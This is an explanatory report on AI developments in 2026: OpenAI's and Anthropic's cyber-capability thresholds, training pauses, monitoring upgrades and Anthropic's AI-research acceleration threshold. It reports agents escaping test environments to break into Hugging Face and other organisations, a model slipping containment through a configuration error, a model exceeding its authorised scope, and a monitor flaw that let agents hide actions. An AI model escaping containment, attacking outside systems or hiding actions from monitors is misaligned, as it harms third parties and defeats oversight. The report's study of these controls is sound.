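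## April to October 2026: restricted releases and paused training

Anthropic and OpenAI first responded to the jump in cyber-offence capabilities by restricting who could use their most capable models. In the summer, after agents being tested had reached real systems, both companies also paused some of their training and testing.

### Letting defenders go first

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave access to companies whose products much of the internet depends on, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes this as a head start for defenders. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, according to Quartz (2026). In a draft it had accidentally leaked two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic warned of a coming wave of models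 that could exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders", as quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

OpenAI gave many more people access. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* notes that OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February. The programme makes it easier for security professionals to use OpenAI's models for defensive work, but OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* forbids them to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, along with a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI also gave that version to AISI and its American counterpart for testing.

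The two companies disagreed about how narrow access should be. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity action plan* rejects both unrestricted release and confining the best cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations. It argues that attackers can already do real harm with mid-tier models, because so many systems are old or badly patched. On that view, withholding a strong model from most defenders does more harm than good. But wider access makes it more likely that an attacker will gain access. If attackers controlled one account in 1,000, a programme with 5,000 accounts would have about five such accounts, while one with 50 would probably have none.

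Neither approach could hold attackers back for long, as the quick arrival of GPT-5.5 showed. The Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, said that cheap open-weight models could reproduce many of the discoveries Anthropic had demonstrated. It concluded that defenders could no longer safely assume attackers would lag "by many months", according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*.

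### Advice to everyone else

In April, the British government told business leaders in an open letter that frontier capabilities were now doubling every four months, slightly faster than the estimate AISI published in May. The letter, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, recommended the same steps as for traditional threats, such as getting the government's basic security certificate and signing up for free warnings from the NCSC.

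On 1 May, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, published a post telling organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates fixing newly discovered flaws (SQ Magazine, 2026). Software makers have put off repairs for years, and Whitehouse expected AI to bring about a "forced correction" (Computer Weekly). He advised organisations to update internet-facing devices first and then work inwards (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled "Vulnerability Patch Wave"*). The NCSC also recommended installing updates automatically wherever possible. Its head, Richard Horne, said the time for applying critical fixes was falling from days to minutes (Sky News, *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*, 2026).

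The patch wave results partly from giving defenders the model first. Suppose a hospital's IT team can test and install 100 updates a month and normally receives 80. If AI-assisted discovery triples the number it receives to 240, the team falls behind by 140 a month and has 420 waiting after three months. Each published fix also gives attackers a clue about where the flaw was. A head start for software makers can therefore leave the customers who are slowest to install updates more exposed for a while, although the flaws would have been there anyway.

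### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyber-offence. A model is High if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

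OpenAI does not release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, because a model this capable could cause severe harm if it were stolen or acted without permission.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, the first time it had done so for any model. It protected the model with several layers of safeguards, including training it to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how people used it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* acknowledges that no system can fully prevent misuse without also severely limiting defensive work. OpenAI meant trusted access to ease that conflict.

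Six months later, OpenAI similarly concluded that it could not rule out capabilities at the higher level, Critical, in Astra, a model still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says that OpenAI reached this conclusion "last night" after tests over the previous few days. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

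On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, a component of web browsers. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

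This is strong evidence of skill, but Astra failed against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, which left room for doubt about whether the label applied. What counts as "many hardened real-world critical systems" is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI chose a cautious interpretation.

Because of the designation, OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers use Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It also made the public version refuse more often. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt were independent, ten attempts would get past Astra's refusals about 59% of the time and past Sol's almost always, so OpenAI still needs its other safeguards, such as watching for suspicious accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to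 Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in just under seven months. Reaching High could have served as an early warning for Critical, as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to. But when OpenAI first thought it might have a Critical model, it had not finished the controls that such a model needs during development, so it had to pause work while it built them.

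### When agents under test reach real systems

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured evaluations going back to April.

Capability tests measure what a model can do when asked, while incidents show what it does unasked and whether the barriers around it hold. A model can become more capable while misbehaving less. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation behind the July attack, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests. Astra never did, although it was much better at hacking. This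 is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around one known failure, so the result is little evidence of how Astra behaves in other situations.

The July attack also exposed a gap in OpenAI's framework. The agents had been running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the test environment to contain them. The framework's rule about safeguards during development did not apply to them because OpenAI had not yet designated any model as Critical. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, which it considered most risky, and had not monitored every run in which models used tools.

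### How the pauses began and ended

According to OpenAI's report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company traced it to its agents on 20 July. OpenAI then stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and resumed them case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed this second pause on 18 August and cited the early evidence about Astra as a further reason for slowing down. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

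During this time OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. Programs now check each step of a model's work and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated systems for investigation. When an alert is of the most serious kind, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to stop the training run if they cannot. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers.

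On 20 September a model in training used a configuration error to get out of its closed environment and reach an outside chatbot. The new system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that day and resumed on 1 October.

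Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents look for routes to the internet. Some services in its research systems still had limited internet connections, for purposes such as logging. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses, and that the agents found no route to the internet they could easily have used while hiding from its monitors. Its most capable models now train on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training, so containment matters more at that stage.

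Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI also held back a finished model. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back. It did so because of the model's behaviour, which the framework's High and Critical levels do not measure.

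### Has OpenAI revised its framework?

In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 version still appears to be in force, but OpenAI has published parts of what might replace it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says developers should have to document the safety of a leading model's reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability.

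OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety reviews at three stages. A model must pass one review before OpenAI's staff can use it outside research and another before public release. This closes some of the gap that the July attack exposed, because OpenAI no longer waits for a model to be Critical before reviewing it during development. OpenAI also updated its Model Spec in October, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports, but the Spec does not cover when OpenAI must stop training a model.

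### What prompted each response

| Signal | Date (2026) | Actor | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex might be High | February | OpenAI | Stronger safeguards | None, in place at launch |
| Mythos Preview's hacking skill | April | Anthropic | Access for selected defenders only | None, restricted from the start |
| AISI's faster doubling time | February | UK government | Letter to businesses in April | About two months |
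| Anthropic's models reach real systems | From April | Anthropic | Evaluations halted, some training paused | About three months until disclosure |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI | Tool-using runs stopped, then a two-week training pause | About a week until discovery |
| Astra might be Critical | 6 August | OpenAI | Pause of Astra work that lacked new controls | One day until disclosure |
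| Astra meets Critical | 1 September | OpenAI | Limited access to cyber abilities | None, in place at release |
| Model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | OpenAI | 11-day training pause | Same day |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authorised scope in tests | By late September | OpenAI | Release shelved | Unknown |

Only Astra's release was limited because OpenAI judged that a model had met a threshold the company had set in advance. The February safeguards and the 7 August restrictions were introduced because danger could not be ruled out. Incidents led to the longest interruptions, which were OpenAI's two training pauses and Anthropic's halt, though the evidence about Astra also contributed to OpenAI's first pause. Anthropic justified Project Glasswing on the grounds that it gave defenders a head start.

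The British letter is the only response in the table that cited a measured rate of progress. OpenAI wrote in August that capabilities were "rapidly accelerating" but gave no figure, and its framework contained no instructions for responding to such acceleration.

### Did the safeguards work?

On a favourable reading, the companies had rules, followed them and accepted the delays. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of concluding that it might be Critical, and released the model only after adding protections. Mia Glaese, who leads research at OpenAI, said the company was committed to higher standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. Detection also improved. OpenAI took about a week to trace the July attack to its own agents, but noticed the September breach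 in 15 minutes. When it replayed the July activity through the new system, an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay favoured the system because its designers already knew what had happened, but the September alert came during an actual breach.

Critics can answer that the companies acted late and on their own terms. OpenAI extended its monitoring and isolation only after its agents had attacked other companies. It has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also decided when each pause could end. It restarted its largest training run, for a future version of Astra, four days before declaring Astra Critical, and announced the October restart three weeks after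 it happened. OpenAI says training will stay offline until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what those safeguards would be.

Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, each sent a researcher into OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to review its monitoring. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI later said it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. They wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Some secrecy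 is reasonable, since a detailed account of a flaw could help an attacker or a misbehaving agent. But OpenAI's assurance that agents could not easily escape unnoticed depends on the same monitoring that the reviewers had found a way around.

The record supports a favourable view of OpenAI's release decisions more than of its internal development. The company had planned for people misusing a released model, and its safeguards against misuse were ready when Astra came out. It had planned much less for a model causing harm during training or testing, and built many of the protections against this only after harm had occurred. Giving an outside reviewer the power to check the fixes before training restarted would have answered much of the criticism without requiring OpenAI to publish its weaknesses.

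## February to September 2026: a safety threshold defined by the speed of progress

Most safety thresholds describe what a single model can do. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes a threshold that can also depend on how fast AI as a whole is improving. Anthropic can meet this threshold without any model passing a particular test if the pace of progress doubles and automated AI research is plausibly a substantial cause.

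### Why research speed matters in every domain

If AI research speeds up, people may have less time to prepare for each danger, because the same research improves models' skill at hacking, biology and persuasion. Anthropic gives this as a reason for the threshold, writing that faster AI research alone could make all the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly".

Suppose a dangerous level of capability is four doublings away, and capability now doubles every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated for cyber tasks. The table shows how much time would be left if progress sped up today.

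| Pace of progress compared with now | Same | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.9 times | Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the dangerous level | 19 months | 16 months | 13 months | 10 months | 9 months |

Progress at 1.9 times the normal pace would fall short of Anthropic's threshold, but would leave defenders almost as little time as a doubling of the pace would.

The effect would probably differ between domains. Faster research could quickly improve a model's advice about growing a virus, but it would not remove the practical obstacles to an attack. It could also help developers build better safeguards sooner, but would do little to speed up the installation of software updates.

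### Two ways to meet the threshold

One way to reach the threshold is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model that did 95% of their work but needed people to choose the research questions would not qualify.

The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has four conditions:

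- Anthropic must "observe or expect" aggregate AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate.
- The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
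- It must seem likely that progress will accelerate even more if the trend continues.

Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as making two years of normal progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, with a threefold gain from more computing power and another threefold gain from better algorithms, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year to meet this definition. Growth of 18-fold, twice the usual ninefold, would be only about 1.3 times the normal rate. If computing power kept growing threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold to reach 81-fold growth, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress in one year.

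These conditions leave Anthropic a lot of discretion. The company does not say how confident it must be to "expect" a doubling, or how soon the doubling must come. It also has to estimate how fast it would progress without AI, because nobody can observe that rate directly. "Plausible" is a fairly low standard for deciding that AI is the cause.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic has had a threshold for accelerating AI research since Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), but has reworded it several times.

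| Version | What counted as dramatic acceleration |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model able to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" |
| May 2025 | One year's observed or projected growth in effective compute equals two average years from 2018 to 2024 |
| February 2026 | A model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Observed or expected progress is double the rate expected without significant help from AI |
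| July 2026 | Progress must also be double the fastest extended rate observed without such help |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) quantified the acceleration. It estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year, from a 4.2-fold gain in computing power, a 2.8-fold gain from better algorithms and a threefold gain from improvements after training. Fitting two years of such growth into one would mean a 35²-fold increase, or roughly a thousandfold. This version already allowed Anthropic to act on a projection, as the "observe or expect" wording of April 2026 later did.

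The February 2026 wording could mean either faster AI progress or more productive researchers. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant faster progress. The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required only that the trend "could lead" to more acceleration, while the July version requires that this seem likely.

The July change affects a case in which AI contributes a great deal but progress does not speed up. Suppose each generation of models makes research 20% faster than the one before, but the next improvement is also 20% harder to find, so a new generation still arrives every six months. After four generations, research is about twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic could have counted this as a doubling under the April wording, but not under the July wording, because progress is no faster than at the start. Anthropic explains that the threshold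 is meant to capture the onset of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and that a steady trend might simply continue.

That is a reasonable way to detect a runaway process, but it makes the threshold less useful for judging lead time, because a fast pace can leave defenders too little time even if it stays constant.

The threshold also depends on the baseline. If AI did not cause the speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024, the July wording requires Anthropic to use the faster pace since then as its baseline. On Epoch's index, progress would then have to double from 15.5 points a year to 31. Doubling the older rate of 8.3 points would give only about 17, which is close to the current pace. Anthropic uses its own index rather than Epoch's, but a faster baseline would raise the threshold on any index.

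### What Anthropic must do when it meets the threshold

Meeting the threshold does not automatically require Anthropic to pause. The company plans to do ambitious security research to protect its models from the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It will test its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and try to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It will publish its progress and findings in the Risk Reports it issues every three to six months.

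GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety targets. Anthropic does not consider the targets themselves binding. It had started some of the work early and said in April that it had launched its planned security research projects.

External review is a firmer obligation. Anthropic must give an outside reviewer the full text of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. It must do this within a week of sending the report to its board, and ask the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer could expose weak reasoning but not block a decision, because Anthropic's chief executive and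 its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its safeguards are adequate.

Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The second is when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Either situation would be hard to establish. For example, GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills within weeks of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview, so clear evidence of a lasting lead could be rare.

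### The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If it could not protect a model's parameters to the ASL-3 standard when required, it would pause training any equally or more capable model. A dramatic acceleration in research would have required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to prevent theft by governments.

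This pledge already had an exception. Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

The February rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its other reasons were that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. For the last reason, it cited a RAND report that called security against the most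 capable state attackers "currently not possible".

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, predicted that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people. It pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had said it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments.

Anthropic's argument is strongest for safeguards that require government help, because a company could wait years for them. It is weaker for safeguards that a company can finish in weeks. OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn showed that a leading developer can briefly stop some of its training to improve its monitoring. Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but outsiders can rely on that much less than on a promise to pause.

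### Faster staff are not the same as faster progress

A tool can save researchers a lot of time on one activity without speeding up their whole job by nearly as much. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s).

Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and AI makes coding eight times faster. A job that took 16 hours now takes eight hours of other work and one hour of coding. The overall speed-up is 16/9, or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time, the job would still take eight hours, so the speed-up could not exceed two.

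Measuring how much code people write does not solve this problem. Anthropic has reported that its staff each added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. This figure may overstate the increase in useful coding, because AI may write more lines to do the same job, and staff may use it for small projects they would not have thought worth the effort before.

Faster researchers do not speed up AI progress by the same factor either, because progress also depends on computing power. A researcher who thinks of twice as many experiments still has to wait for chips to run them. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, an essay from spring 2026, estimates that making staff 1.6 times as productive would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. A simple formula consistent with that estimate is

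pace of progress = (staff productivity)^0.39.

Under this formula, staff would have to become about six times as productive to double the pace. A fourfold gain would raise the pace 1.7-fold, but with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.39, the same gain would more than double it. Whether Anthropic has met its threshold can therefore depend on how much of its progress comes from people's work and how much from computing power.

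### Leading and lagging indicators

Lagging indicators, such as benchmark scores, show a change in the pace of research only after that research is finished. If research sped up in January, the first model to benefit might not come out until summer, and analysts might need several more models to tell a new trend from noise.

Leading indicators can show the change earlier. They include how much research AI systems do, how much time they save staff, and how often they complete long research tasks without help. But researchers have to estimate how much each one affects progress, because a company could automate a large share of its routine work and progress only slightly faster.

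*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction. It considers AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid capability gains. It recommends that companies monitor this acceleration in a standard way, because outsiders would have to infer it from much weaker evidence. But companies may not want to share figures that could help competitors or attract regulators. The report also suggests tracking several imperfect indicators together instead of looking for a single definitive one.

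Anthropic's threshold covers expected progress, so the company can act on leading indicators instead of waiting for benchmark scores, which could give it months more to prepare. But outsiders can check a benchmark trend more easily than a company's forecast about its own unreleased models.

### What Anthropic's evidence showed

On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, a lower threshold in its policy at the time. But it added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

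Anthropic's February Risk Report concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. In a review published in May, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, METR said the argument did not account for the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it.

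METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests had since provided more evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. METR recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and more use of leading indicators.

Todd reports that Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, a fourfold rise in productivity from the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, compared with a median estimate of twofold for Opus 4.6. In a survey of 18 researchers, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Even if these 18 were a random sample, a survey this small would be consistent with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of staff thinking it could already do the job.

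Such estimates may also be too high. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. This is a good reason to treat the estimates by Anthropic's staff with caution, although the tools have improved greatly since then and the staff may still have gained from them. Todd cites an outside estimate of 1.6-fold, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

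In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that AI was still far from causing a sustained doubling in its rate of progress. It said most of the gains were in engineering rather than in deciding which research to do. That conclusion is compatible with staff becoming several times more productive, because the threshold is defined by the resulting progress.

The August Risk Report described a clearer acceleration. Leading indicators pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2", according to the report as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had not caused the faster progress of 2025, but thought AI had become a key factor in sustaining that pace. "Less than a factor of 2" could mean a small speed-up or one just short of the threshold, and METR later argued that the public report understated the speed-up.

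In September, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision. The estimated share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the result could be affected if Claude misjudges its own contribution.

The index shows rapid automation, but it does not measure the pace of progress. If AI completed 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller if Claude leads mostly unimportant work, or larger if it also speeds up work that people lead. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Work that Claude leads under supervision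 may not meet their definition of substantial automation, but its share rose to 26% in six months, which suggests that this threshold could soon matter.

### The case against an AI-driven acceleration

On Anthropic's capability index, Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months, or in three if counted from Opus 4.6 to a full release. But when Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale, the model was roughly on the existing trend. Anthropic's index may contain more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, so a model that is especially good at those would look more exceptional on it.

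Todd thinks Mythos Preview was probably a fluke or the result of an unusually large training run. It cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much bigger model, and Anthropic could not keep increasing model size at that rate. Even Anthropic staff's estimates of how much Opus 4.6 helped them were too low to explain a threefold jump in the pace of progress. Todd does not rule out a feedback loop and suggests watching whether the next few models are also above trend.

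For a feedback loop to accelerate progress, AI must also speed up research by more than research gets harder. In the earlier example, each generation made research 20% faster but the next improvement was 20% harder to find, so the time between generations stayed at six months. If improvements stopped getting harder to find, that time would fall to 5, 4.2 and then 3.5 months. If they became 30% harder each time, it would rise to 6.5, 7.0 and then 7.6 months, even though AI was helping more and more. Evidence that AI makes researchers faster is therefore not enough to show that progress will keep accelerating.

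Up to September, public benchmarks supported the sceptics. Epoch's index had risen steadily for two years without a second speed-up, and Naam argues that agents have improved more slowly on real work than on tests. But the models released by September came from earlier research, much of it done before Claude led a substantial share of Anthropic's work, so their performance could not show how much faster Claude-led research would produce the next generation.

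## October and November 2026: the speed threshold is judged to be met

During an investigation at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, METR examined test results from unreleased models, which gave an earlier indication of what the company's AI-assisted research was producing. On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. That month, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

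### What METR saw

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on extensive evidence beyond public test scores. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a summary of the data. Anthropic shared figures on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, how much code people wrote and how much it spent on running AI agents. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times, though the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive to share.

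Two Anthropic researchers helped collect and analyse the data. METR thinks these two know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help probably made the work better, but it also means METR relied partly on the company's own experts. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its work, although they give it free access to their models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes.

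METR had not expected to find a large acceleration. Improvements tend to get harder to find, and AI progress depends heavily on computing power, so doubling the pace would probably take a remarkable increase in something else. After seeing the internal evidence, most METR staff on the project concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, though they still disagreed about parts of it. It is somewhat reassuring that they reached a conclusion they had thought unlikely.

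### Two years of progress in one

METR measured the pace with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The AECI uses Epoch's statistical method but different tests. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on how Anthropic uses the method, the AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to Epoch's public data, so AECI scores can't be compared directly with scores on Epoch's index. To check whether progress has sped up, Anthropic fits a line with one bend to the scores, as Epoch did.

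Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR says this means Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the new trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If a dangerous capability were 30 points away, the time to prepare for it would fall from about two years to about one.

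The confidence interval accounts for noise in the trend, but not for the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing. METR therefore also gave its overall judgement that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three recent unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. METR says its speed-up figure is higher than the earlier estimate of 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it included newer models. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, one could still argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying pace had not changed.

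Including unreleased models is fair only if the analyst dates all models in the same way. Suppose a company improves steadily and releases each model three months after its training ends. An analyst who dated the older models by their release and the newest one by the end of its training would count 15 months of progress in the latest 12 months, and wrongly find a 25% speed-up.

A jump could account for part of the result. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. A jump alone does not fit the data. If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, next year's gain would be about 24 points on dprkay's reading and 29 on METR's.

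The estimate also depends on the analyst's choices, such as which models to include and where to let the trend line change slope. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, notes that changing the method moves METR's results by more than the confidence interval. The results reportedly range from 1.1 to 2.9. A result of 1.1 would mean almost no speed-up, so METR's judgement that the pace has doubled cannot rest on the index alone.

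When the analysis includes all developers, the speed-up is reportedly only about 1.4 times. One likely reason is that other companies sped up earlier. If OpenAI's models were already improving quickly before October 2025, the industry's earlier trend was steeper than Anthropic's, so the same recent progress is a smaller speed-up. A company that is catching up can double its own pace while the best models improve only somewhat faster. The lower figure may be more relevant to defenders, who have to prepare for the best models, whoever makes them.

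### Why did Anthropic speed up?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Training compute can grow every year without accelerating progress. If it triples each year, and each tripling adds five points to the index, it contributes five points every year. To contribute ten, it would have to grow ninefold a year. The records METR had of Anthropic's training compute showed no acceleration that could explain the faster progress.

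Other causes remain possible. Anthropic could have hired more researchers, found a better training method or given its staff more computing power for experiments, separate from what it uses for its main training runs. METR lists non-AI causes among the reasons its conclusions might be wrong and thinks such causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

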